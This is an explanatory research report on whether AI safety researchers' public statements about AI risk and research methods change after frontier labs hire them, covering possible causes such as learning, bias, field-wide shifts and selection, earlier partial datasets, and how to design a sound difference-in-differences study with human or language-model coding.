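# Do AI safety researchers' public statements change after they join frontier labs?

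## What is being compared, and what could a change mean?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Much of the field grew up outside the AI industry, in universities, small nonprofits and online forums. Many of its researchers have since taken jobs at the companies whose systems worry them, and some observers suspect that they then begin to talk, or to think, like their employers. In principle anyone can check this, because some of these researchers had a long public record of posts, papers, talks and probability estimates before a company hired them.

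### Frontier labs and the people who join them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes these companies as businesses with profit motives and deep ties to very rich corporations, though the word "lab" suggests a scientific institute. A safety researcher is someone whose main work is to find out how AI models could go wrong and how to prevent it, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities. In this report, a joiner is a safety researcher who already had a public record when a frontier lab hired them.

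There are few AI safety researchers to compare. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, twice the figure for 2022, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. It placed only 85 of the technical researchers at the three main labs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers objected that the lab counts looked too low, and the author, who had worked partly from published research agendas, agreed that they might be. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if the true lab figures are several times higher, probably only dozens of people spoke publicly often enough both before and after joining, so a few unusual individuals can sway any average.

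One reason researchers give for moving to frontier labs is access to the models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems, though some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. MATS Research, which trains people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that nobody outside a frontier lab can study how to build a safety measure into a commercial model, where the difficulty is reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at, say, coding or following instructions. Computing power is also scarce outside the labs. Transformer reported that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), far beyond any university's budget.

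Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, moved to Anthropic from another lab in March 2025. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that he had considered founding a nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a university post, but chose Anthropic mostly because working there would let him influence the design of frontier models before their release. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a related reason. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and that he also wanted direct contact with a process he had so far written about from a distance.

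Money is another reason to join. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Carlsmith also said openly that he planned to accept Anthropic equity, a share in the company's value, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family. Nearly all of these reasons could also change what a person later says, because access gives them new evidence, for example, and equity gives them a stake in the company's success.

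### Why outsiders watch for a change

Hardly anyone outside a lab can examine a model that the lab has not released, so lawmakers, journalists and other scientists rely on the people who can and treat their statements as expert testimony. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The following month the New York City Council took testimony from Coxon and two other former lab researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner. The council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, which it rarely does (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’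 humanity loses control*).

A statement is weaker evidence if the speaker's position dictates it, and both speakers and listeners in these episodes clearly knew that. Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested and so had nothing more to gain from a high valuation of Anthropic (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, means what he says about extinction because he has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it. But one senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

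Some people suspect that researchers paid by a lab will play down the dangers of AI. Others think that talk of extinction is advertising, because it implies that the lab's product is powerful; a commenter under Carlsmith's post called this a very common view. It is therefore not obvious how an employer would influence a researcher's statements. As Benton points out, the chief executives of all three labs have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a new employee who came to sound like them would not necessarily sound less worried. The likely direction is clearer for some individuals. Carlsmith judged himself substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, so he would express less worry if his views moved closer to his colleagues'.

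### Risk statements, method statements and p(doom)

It helps to track two kinds of claim separately. The first is the risk statement, a public claim about how likely or how serious an AI catastrophe is, with or without a number. The Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks made one without a number when he wrote that AI could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quoted Hubinger making one with a number, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

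A method statement is a public claim about which research approaches are promising, necessary or futile. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made one when he called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model arrives at its outputs by studying its internal parts. Transformer reports that Hendrycks blamed the surge on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a lab's opinion about methods can shape what students and funders elsewhere choose to work on. Carlsmith made a broader method statement as he was joining Anthropic, writing that neither the company nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) at an acceptable level of risk.

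The two kinds can change independently. A researcher may still think catastrophe is fairly likely but lose all faith in the technique she used to recommend, or the reverse.

People in the field call a numerical risk estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term is informal and has no agreed definition. The four estimates below come from Hubinger's statement, the New York testimony that Gioino reported, and Carlsmith's post.

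| Speaker | Stated chance | Event | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | roughly one in three | an AI takeover | no date reported |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | more likely than not | humanity loses control of AI | "on the current path" |
| Joe Carlsmith, then joining Anthropic | "double-digit" | AI destroys the entire future of the human species | no date given |

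These four people can't be ranked from least to most worried by their figures, because the figures cover different outcomes and rest on different assumptions. People might survive a takeover, so Turner could accept Hubinger's number without changing his own. Coxon's estimate assumes that the world carries on as it is, and he could give a much lower one for a world that slowed down. One person's estimates from different years can also be hard to compare. Somebody who gives a 30% chance of takeover in one year and a 20% chance of extinction in another may not have changed her mind.

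### Five explanations for a lower number

Suppose Ruth, a university researcher, writes on her blog in 2024 that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 30%. A frontier lab hires her in 2025. In 2026 a podcast host asks for her current figure, and she says 20%, using the same definition of catastrophe and the same date. At least five things could explain the change.

Ruth may have learned something new, perhaps from internal test results that were better than she had feared. Lab staff do see evidence that outsiders lack, though in late 2026 much of it seemed to give reason for more worry. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far stronger than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. If Ruth had learned that, she would more likely have gone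 from 30% to 40%. People can also learn things that change their views without joining a lab. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith worked through the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and he wrote that doing so had made him more pessimistic.

Alternatively, the job may have biased Ruth, so that she sincerely believes 20% but the evidence did not lead her there. She eats lunch every day with people who think things will probably turn out fine, she likes them, and a large part of her wealth depends on the company. Before he started, Carlsmith listed both the echo chamber and the money as dangers, but he declined to promise that he would never come to agree with his new colleagues. In the discussion under his post, an Anthropic employee who holds equity said that social surroundings, status and the wish not to hurt people's feelings probably biased him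 a good deal, and the equity hardly at all. Another commenter answered that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence of its absence. Bias and learning can feel identical to the person whose view changes. The difference is whether a careful person with no job at the lab, shown the same material, would have moved just as far.

The third possibility is that views changed across the whole field. Suppose Ruth's old university colleagues also used to say 30% and now say 20%. Then Ruth would presumably have changed her estimate even if she had stayed at the university. If they now say 25%, the shared shift accounts for five of her ten points and leaves five to explain. (Subtracting the outsiders' change from the joiners' change is called difference-in-differences.) Views across a field can shift abruptly. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and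 Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation, and calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier companies. By autumn, a researcher hired that summer might well have sounded more alarmed wherever she worked.

Ruth's statements may also change while her beliefs stay the same, which is an audience effect. A few hundred specialists read her blog in 2024, but by 2026 a reporter can put her number in a headline with her company's name. She might still think 30% but say 20% because it causes less trouble. It is equally possible that she thought 20% all along and used to say 30% because her readers expected pessimism. Company rules on speech can produce this effect, but so can much softer pressures. Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except when writing about his own work there, and he still expected informal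 pressure. He also expected the public to receive and scrutinise his views differently once he had the job, which might discourage him from speaking about some subjects.

The last explanation, which applies only to groups, is a change in who is left to speak. Suppose the lab hired Ruth and two other researchers in 2025, and all three had said 30%. A year later Ruth says 20%, the second still says 30% and the third says 40%, so their average is unchanged. Then the third, being the most worried, resigns, and a survey of the lab's current staff finds an average of 25%. The five-point fall is an artefact of survivorship, a form of selection in which only the people who stay and keep talking remain in the data. Selection can also happen at hiring, if the lab picked Ruth because her posts were already growing more hopeful.

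Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, and Coxon resigned in September. All three went on to give grave warnings, but a survey of lab employees that October would have missed them. It would still have included Hubinger and Marks, so some people willing to sound alarmed were still at the labs.

These explanations can all be true at once. Half of Ruth's ten-point change might reflect a shift in views across the field, and the rest might come from things she learned and new caution about what she says in public.

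### When the number stays the same

Influences can also cancel out, so an unchanged public estimate doesn't show that the job had no effect. Suppose Ruth says 30% in both 2024 and 2026. Internal results may have raised her private estimate to 40% while caution kept her public one at 30%. Or her old colleagues may have moved from 30% to 40% in the meantime, leaving her ten points below the people she used to agree with. She may also just be repeating a figure that everyone already associates with her, without having reconsidered it.

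Public records can hide much of this. Carlini wrote that his steady stream of papers from Google DeepMind would have looked normal from outside, even though approval to publish had become much harder to get and he had managed it only by pushing hard for it. His case concerns papers, but the same thing could happen with stated probabilities. The employees who spoke to Mills are a closer parallel, since most of them spoke anonymously. A reader could not have relied on anything they may have said publicly under their own names as a full account of what they feared.

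Carlsmith felt lucky to have stated many of his core views publicly before joining a company. This also helps outsiders, who can compare his later statements with the earlier ones. But publishing a position also creates pressure to stick to it, so a person may keep repeating it for a while after they stop fully believing it.

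## Has anyone compared these statements systematically?

No study seems to have compared what named safety researchers said before and after a frontier lab hired them. However, this is based on only one general web query and one query of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2024 onwards. The search left out news archives and could easily have missed a student thesis or someone's private spreadsheet.

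*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) had the closest design, comparing people's answers before and after an event at Harvard University. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Researchers can therefore match one person's earlier and later answers if they plan for it in advance. But nobody in the study changed jobs, and newcomers were the most likely to change their views. A safety researcher with a long public record has heard the arguments many times and would presumably change their views less.

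Other attempts have been partial, and most of the people who made them were trying to settle some other question.

### A list of worried insiders

In an online forum exchange, one participant wrote that nobody in the AI industry seems to think they are signing their own death warrant. Another replied that plenty of people at the top labs put their p(doom) above 80%. When pressed for names, the lab employees' defenders gave a short list. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had been at 80% about a year before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, had given 65% about two years before, and the person who listed him thought the number had risen since. The other examples were vaguer. They included some pessimists at Anthropic, based on a colleague's word, and probably a couple of people at DeepMind who thought doom was more likely than not.

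The list shows that some lab employees were very worried, though only one of the two people with a figure had reached 80%. The reply to it was that these people had always worked on safety, so they may have chosen the field because they were already afraid. If someone who had been building more capable systems became frightened and switched to safety work, that would suggest that understanding the technology leads to fear.

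That is a good reply on whether technical insight makes people afraid, which is what the two sides were arguing about. It matters less for how a lab job affects people. The theologians are the right people to study for that, provided someone recorded their beliefs before they were hired. The list gives only one number per person, so someone listed at 65% could have come down from 90% or up from 40%. A two-year-old figure may even predate the job, in which case it isn't evidence of how lab employees talk.

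### Aird's database of estimates

Michael Aird began a much larger collection in April 2020 for the research group Convergence Analysis. In the post announcing it, *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), he complained that people kept relying on one informal survey from 2008, which reportedly had 13 participants. He thought its numbers had influenced his own choice of career. He hoped that putting many estimates side by side would stop readers from anchoring on any one of them.

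That purpose required estimates from many people, and the database has far fewer from the same person at different times. A copy of the spreadsheet that Aird (2020) had updated that May gives each estimate a row, with columns for the estimator, date, event, figure and source, but not the employer. A reader would not learn from it that Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI in 2019 when he guessed that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%.

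The main sheet has nine rows on AI, with figures from 0.05% to 50%. Only Stuart Armstrong appears in two of them. In a 2014 interview, he put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at 33%, 40% or 50%, depending on the kind of AI and the point in the conversation. A 2015 report he wrote with Dennis Pamlin gave a 0–10% chance that, within a hundred years, AI would end human life or cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Armstrong worked at the University of Oxford throughout and had not joined a lab. The drop probably reflects the different question, the time limit and the co-author more than a loss of worry.

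The notes beside another row record a change of view. Rohin Shah had given about 5% for one route to catastrophe, and Aird thought Shah had since moved to about 9% because he had become more pessimistic about AI developing in sudden jumps. But Shah had described the 5% as his opinion before he took other people's views into account, so a later figure that did take them into account could differ even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

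Some of the numbers are also very noisy. Christiano called his 10% "kind of a random number" and warned, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." If that is typical, a difference of five or even ten points between interviews several years apart may not reflect a change of view. Aird added that people who publish estimates tend to be unusually concerned about existential risk, and that many had probably seen one another's figures. If two people's numbers move together, they may have reacted to the same evidence, or one may have copied the other.

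Statements without numbers are even harder to compare. When a reader suggested adding the physicist Frank Tipler, who had said he now thought humans would be wiped out this century, Aird entered the quotation but left the estimate blank. He wasn't confident that people who talk this way mean a probability above 50%. Anyone scoring joiners' unnumbered risk statements would face the same decision repeatedly, and might well decide differently for someone they already suspected of softening their views.

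Aird last updated his sheet on 1 May 2023 and invited others to build an improved copy. Carlini, Carlsmith and Coxon all joined Anthropic after that date. Newer tools could make it easier to collect statements. One developer has built a search engine over 392 podcast episodes, many of them interviews with safety researchers, and has used it to contrast speakers' p(doom) figures. It might also find one guest's appearances several years apart. Surveys that record respondents' employers would supply the employer column missing from Aird's sheet, but a single survey can't show how any respondent's view has changed.

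### Executives' statements and Anthropic's promises

Journalists have paid more attention to change over time, mainly among chief executives. One compilation from late 2024 collected statements about extinction by the heads of large technology companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay in October 2024 on how good the world could become, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Jeff Bezos of Amazon dismissed the danger in both 2018 and 2023.

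The compiler suspected that investors, lawyers and regulators had put pressure on the AI executives, but acknowledged that their views might have changed as the technology developed. A reader offered a harsher theory, that Altman had used fear to win funding and support, then stopped when playing down the risk became more profitable. The same few quotations fit all three explanations. The compiler also chose them from hundreds of public remarks, and another compiler could have chosen others.

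None of this applies easily to researchers who join an existing lab. Altman and Amodei helped found the companies they run, so neither was hired into a culture already in place there, and each speaks for his company to investors and legislators. A safety researcher faces less of that pressure, though perhaps more from colleagues and managers.

Critics of Anthropic have compared early statements with later conduct instead. One essay argues that the founders claimed to put safety first, yet several had led OpenAI's work to rapidly scale up language models and had then started a competitor. Its author says that it is not a balanced analysis. Another post lists commitments that Anthropic allegedly made and broke, and concludes that the company is untrustworthy.

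A reader commenting on the second post, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, objected that lab leaders sometimes need to change their minds. He asked how much evidence of deception, if any, a gap between words and actions provides. He also wanted critics to state a standard of behaviour and measure Anthropic against it. Another reader replied that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and that its intentions mattered little in deciding whether to trust its next commitment.

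I think the right answer depends on what kind of statement it was.

A company that doesn't do what it promised has broken its promise, whatever its leaders were thinking. A researcher who used to say 30% and now says 20% has only changed an opinion, which isn't a commitment. Most of what joiners say in public is opinion, so the first reader's objection fully applies to it. It would help to know whether the speaker acknowledged the change and gave reasons for it, which two quotations alone don't show.

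### Studies of researchers who left universities

The closest systematic work comes from economists and other scholars of innovation. They track AI researchers, few of them safety specialists, who move from universities to industry, and measure their papers, patents and citations.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to industry, especially from elite institutions to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It also used difference-in-differences to compare the citations of researchers who moved with those of similar researchers who stayed. The movers' influence rose at first, then declined as they spent longer in industry. A later paper, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that movers' work also tended to become less novel.

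Companies do not hire at random, which makes such results harder to interpret. The 2025 paper found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, reports, probably from the same research, that the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. People hired at a high point may do less remarkable work afterwards wherever they are.

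*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) isolates one part of this selection. Using data on 150,000 computer science researchers, the paper compares those whose submissions to a leading AI conference were accepted with similar researchers whose submissions were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Researchers published less after they moved, and the paper estimates that the public lost about 1,000 AI papers a year as a result.

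The most detailed comparison is *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), which links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to United States employment records from 2001 to 2021. It compares researchers who left academia with those of the same field and age who moved from one academic post to another in the same year. Because both groups changed jobs, the comparison removes at least the differences between people who move and people who stay. Movers may be more ambitious, for example, or other employers may have just noticed them.

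For each of the three years before and after the move, the estimate is the gap in output between the two groups minus the gap in the year just before the move. The tests showed little sign that the people leaving academia had already been losing interest in publishing, which would probably have appeared in the earlier gaps. Three years after the move, the estimate for the number of papers was −1.04 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^−1.04 is about 0.35, someone who would otherwise have published three papers that year published about one. The chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 percentage points. Patents rose to more than six times the expected number.

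These effects are large, but they reflect everything that changes with the job. Earnings rose 63% more for people who went to industry than for those who stayed in academia, and their tasks and their employers' publication rules presumably changed too. Akcigit and colleagues also count every employer outside higher education as "industry", including nonprofit research institutes. The job changes they analysed end in 2018, before most hiring of safety researchers.

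A study that does not follow individuals would provide even less evidence about researchers who join labs. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), for example, compares the novelty and impact of papers by academic, industry and mixed teams. If industry papers differ, it could be because companies change researchers or because they hire different ones.

### Why papers are easier to follow than opinions

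A published paper usually gives its date, its authors and their employers. Databases such as OpenAlex hold millions of these records in one format, so a program can detect a move from a change in affiliation and count the person's publications before and after it. Opinions about catastrophe are harder to compare because they are scattered over podcasts, forum comments and talks, and often don't answer the same question. The larger publication studies also cover tens of thousands of researchers, while a study of safety researchers who joined frontier labs would cover perhaps a few dozen.

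Jurowetzki and colleagues left it to future research to compare the papers people wrote before and after they moved. Software could now do some of that comparison, and it might show which methods a safety researcher had taken up or abandoned. It would be less useful for tracking statements about risk, since few technical papers include their authors' p(doom).

Akcigit and colleagues point out that researchers who leave academia publish much less, so they disappear even from publication records just when their careers become most interesting. The employment records solved this problem because they show where people work whether or not they publish. No similar record exists for opinions. If a safety researcher joins a lab and stops giving probabilities, an employment record can confirm that she still works there, but not what probability she would have given.

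## How would a sound comparison be made?

A sound study would choose people first and then look for their statements. The forum list of worried insiders and the compilation of executives' remarks both started from quotations that somebody remembered. People are more likely to remember a researcher who is very frightened or has changed her mind than one who has said roughly the same thing for years.

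### Listing every joiner

A study of credit-rating analysts shows how to avoid this. These analysts assess how safe bonds are, and some later join investment banks. Kempf followed the careers of 229 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, linked them to the 22,188 securities they rated between 2000 and 2010, and identified those who left for a bank. Inclusion in the dataset did not depend on whether an analyst's ratings had caused a scandal.

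Something similar is possible for AI researchers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* covered 60,701 of them and found that about 8% had moved from academia to industry. But it relied on published papers, and some safety researchers mostly write forum posts. LinkedIn profiles would fill part of the gap, but *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), which searched consulting firms for people capable of AI research, notes that LinkedIn may cover some companies and regions poorly. It would be safer to combine profiles with the author lists on labs' papers, training programmes' alumni lists and researchers' own announcements.

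The study also needs a rule for which researchers to include. It might include anyone whose main work was safety in the year before a frontier lab hired them and who made at least five risk or method statements in the three years before that. The rule should not require statements made after hiring, because that would exclude everyone who stopped making them.

### Collecting and coding the statements

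For each person on the list, the investigator would gather every post, comment, talk and interview from fixed periods, say three years before hiring and two years after. Fixed periods prevent the investigator from including a striking remark from 2015 for one person without looking back as far for another. Each item needs a date, a venue and a note of the likely audience, so that forum comments are compared with each other and not with testimony to legislators. The date should be when the person wrote or spoke, if known.

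Software that analyzes interviews has to work out who is speaking, and mistakes can distort the results. If a podcast host asks "so you're at 50%?" and the transcript credits the line to Ruth, the imaginary researcher who joined a lab in 2025, the data will include a p(doom) she never stated. Chen (2026), in *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse*, tried two ways of separating guests from interviewers in 256 YouTube interviews with 41 public figures. The choice of method hardly changed the share of negative sentences, but it had a much larger effect on the correlation between how negative and how emphatic each speaker was across interviews. For speakers with only four or five interviews, switching methods moved that correlation by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.13 for the four people with at least 16. A study of joiners should therefore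 use simple measures for people with few interviews, such as how often they call catastrophe likely, and look for subtler patterns only in the few people with many.

For each risk statement, coders would then record the outcome, the time limit, any condition, and either the stated probability or a position on a short scale from "negligible" to "more likely than not". For each method statement, they would record the approach and whether the speaker called it promising, necessary or futile. They would also need rules for jokes, descriptions of someone else's opinion, and sentences such as "I wouldn't be shocked if this went badly".

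Such rules make a large difference. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If coders disagree on 10% of statements when chance alone would produce 40% disagreement, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.75. The students reached 0.87 when looking for negative campaigning, but −0.02, slightly worse than chance, when looking for emotive rhetoric. On one task, they reached about 0.27 with vague instructions. After they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, the same three people reached 0.64 on the same texts. This is just below 0.67, the level under which Krippendorff considers agreement poor, though these students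 had no training or practice round. Judging whether a statement "sounds worried about AI" is probably closer to identifying emotive rhetoric than negative campaigning, so anyone studying researchers who join labs should expect to rewrite the codebook several times.

Some statements will stay ambiguous however good the rules are. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting them both ways and reporting the range. Suppose that, of 100 statements researchers made before joining a lab, 40 clearly call the risk grave, 50 clearly do not and 10 could go either way. The share calling the risk grave is then between 40% and 50%. If the figures after joining are 32, 58 and 10, the share is between 32% and 42%. The study should then report that the true change could be anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 2.

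Coders should not know who employed the speaker or when the statement was made. A lab's name could affect their ratings, as party labels did in an experiment with Austrian party manifestos. Ten people rated 200 statements on immigration, each with a randomly chosen party label or none. They were 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive when it had the Green Party's label than when it had no label. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated the experiment with four language models, since superseded, and the same label raised the chance by about 46 points.

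Deleting a speaker's name may not hide who they are. A mention of GPT-4 helps date a post, and a well-known writer's style or favourite argument can reveal who wrote it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent with web search correctly identified 67% of 338 users of the forum Hacker News after direct identifiers were removed from their profiles. A partial remedy is to ask coders to guess the employer and the year after they code the statements, then check whether the results change without the statements they guessed correctly.

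### Can language models do the coding?

A few dozen joiners and their comparison group could produce many thousands of statements, which a language model could label. Recent models seem to be about as reliable as lightly trained people. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label the same texts as their students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, with an average alpha of 0.61, all but the oldest model agreed with the students at between 0.47 and 0.64. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the texts or the instructions.

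The task most like coding safety researchers' statements comes from cognitive science, where some authors think the brain really carries out certain probability calculations and others treat the calculations as a useful mathematical tool. Few say outright which view they hold, so *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) used three LLMs to infer it from 6,858 quotations in 210 articles. The models' ratings agreed fairly well on single quotations (alpha 0.76) and almost perfectly on the ranking of articles (correlations of 0.96 to 0.97), because errors on single quotations largely cancel out over a whole article. But on the 859 hedged quotations in the middle of the scale between the two views, alpha was only 0.16.

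That is a serious weakness here, because people often hedge when they talk about catastrophe. Averaging over many statements would help, as it did for the articles, but only if people hedge about as much after joining a lab as before. If a lab job makes someone more guarded, more of her later statements will be hedged, and those are the statements coded least accurately.

Kucuk and colleagues also had problems that could easily recur in a study of joiners. In one early version, the models scored well on agreement partly because nearly all of them chose the midpoint of each category. Some early instructions also named the most common answer, which made the models more likely to choose it. Similarly, a prompt that mentioned the theory that researchers soften after joining a lab would probably bias the models towards finding that they do. Claude's scores were also about 4.6 points lower than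 GPT-5.1's on a 100-point scale. If an investigator coded the earlier statements with one model and the later ones with another, the switch alone could look like a change in the researchers' views.

Models can also confuse a text's mood with its position, according to *Rethinking stance detection* (2025). A researcher who writes that she is thrilled to join a team working to stop AI from killing everyone is describing a grave risk in a cheerful tone. New employees presumably write many sentences like that.

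Even fairly accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to redo 37 labeling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time, and missed effects were more common than false ones. For results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, the error rate approached 70%. Choosing among the models and a handful of prompt rewordings could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

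As Nakamura and colleagues might reply, human labels can also be wrong, and some of these errors are probably honest disagreements over ambiguous texts. But ambiguity can't explain all of the risk, because Baumann and colleagues found that it was no lower on tasks where people agreed with one another. Newer models should do better, but investigators would still be wise to publish their choice of model and the prompt before looking at any results.

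The strongest models are awkward to use here because they come from the companies whose employees' statements they would be classifying. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did about as well as the proprietary ones in Nakamura and colleagues' tests, so one from a company outside the study would be a useful check. With so few joiners, though, people could code all the risk statements themselves and use models to search the archives and flag difficult cases. Baumann and colleagues found that as few as 100 human labels, used alone, kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

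### Subtracting the change among outsiders

A sound comparison would then match each joiner with one or more researchers who stayed outside the frontier labs and who resemble the joiner in research topic, years in the field, earlier statements and how often they speak in public. Ideally, some of them also changed jobs at about the same time, as Akcigit and colleagues' comparison group did, perhaps from a university to a nonprofit. The statements compared should come from the same calendar months, because opinion changed between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026.

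The difference-in-differences estimate is then

(joiners after − joiners before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose the joiners' average estimate of the probability of the same catastrophe falls from 30% to 22%, while the comparison group's falls from 30% to 25%. The joiners' estimate fell by 8 percentage points and the comparison group's by 5, so joining a lab is associated with an additional fall of 3 points.

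A comparison can reasonably use log-odds instead of percentage points. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 30% chance has odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 30% | 22% | −8 | −0.42 |
| Comparison group | 30% | 25% | −5 | −0.25 |
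| Difference-in-differences | | | −3 | −0.17 |

Since e^−0.17 is about 0.85, the odds joiners gave to catastrophe ended up roughly 15% lower than if their views had changed as outsiders' did. The probability and log-odds scales lead to the same conclusion here because both groups started with the same estimate and stayed well away from 0 and 1.

Percentage points and log-odds diverge near 0% and 100%. A fall in estimated risk from 2% to 1% halves the risk and lowers the log-odds by 0.70, while a fall from 50% to 49%, also one point, lowers them by only 0.04. The choice of scale can even reverse the result. If joiners' estimates fall from 10% to 5% while outsiders' fall from 40% to 30%, the joiners' fall is smaller in percentage points (5 against 10) but larger in log-odds (0.75 against 0.44).

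Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that the method is valid on every scale only if, in essence, one of three conditions holds: who joins is close to random, the distribution of opinion in each group stays the same over time, or the population is a mix of one part that meets the first condition and another that meets the second. None of these is likely for safety researchers. The best protection is to match people who start from similar figures, choose the main scale in advance and report results on both scales. A study using log-odds also needs a rule for answers of 0% or 100%, which have no finite log-odds.

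### Why the hiring date is a poor boundary

People can start to change well before the hiring date, which has so far separated "before" from "after". Stock analysts, who publish forecasts about companies, sometimes go to work for a company they cover. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found that these analysts skewed their forecasts, price targets and recommendations in their future employer's favour during their last year as analysts. An earlier version, *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, reported that they also grew more pessimistic about other companies.

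To test other explanations, such as companies hiring people who were already hopeful by temperament, Lourie looked at analysts who had spent at least a year in another job before moving to a company they once covered. Business Insider reported that this group showed no shift in their final year as analysts, which fits the theory that the others were courting an employer. A safety researcher could also court a lab through her public statements, or she could honestly come to think better of the lab's approach and apply for that reason. In both cases, a comparison that starts the day before she was hired would miss most of the change.

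A paper that a researcher drafted at her university may appear four months after she joins a lab, and a podcast she recorded before the move may come out after it. A study that sorts statements by publication date will count both as statements by a lab employee.

An event study, which Akcigit and colleagues used for publications, shows the timing of any change better than a single before-and-after comparison. It repeats the difference-in-differences calculation for each month before and after hiring, always using the same reference period as the "before", and plots the results. For each matched outsider, month zero is the month the joiner was hired.

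Plotting statements by time relative to each researcher's hiring date would show whether a change began before hiring, for example nine months earlier. With a few dozen people, who might each state a probability once or twice a year, the plot would have to group statements by half-year instead of by month.

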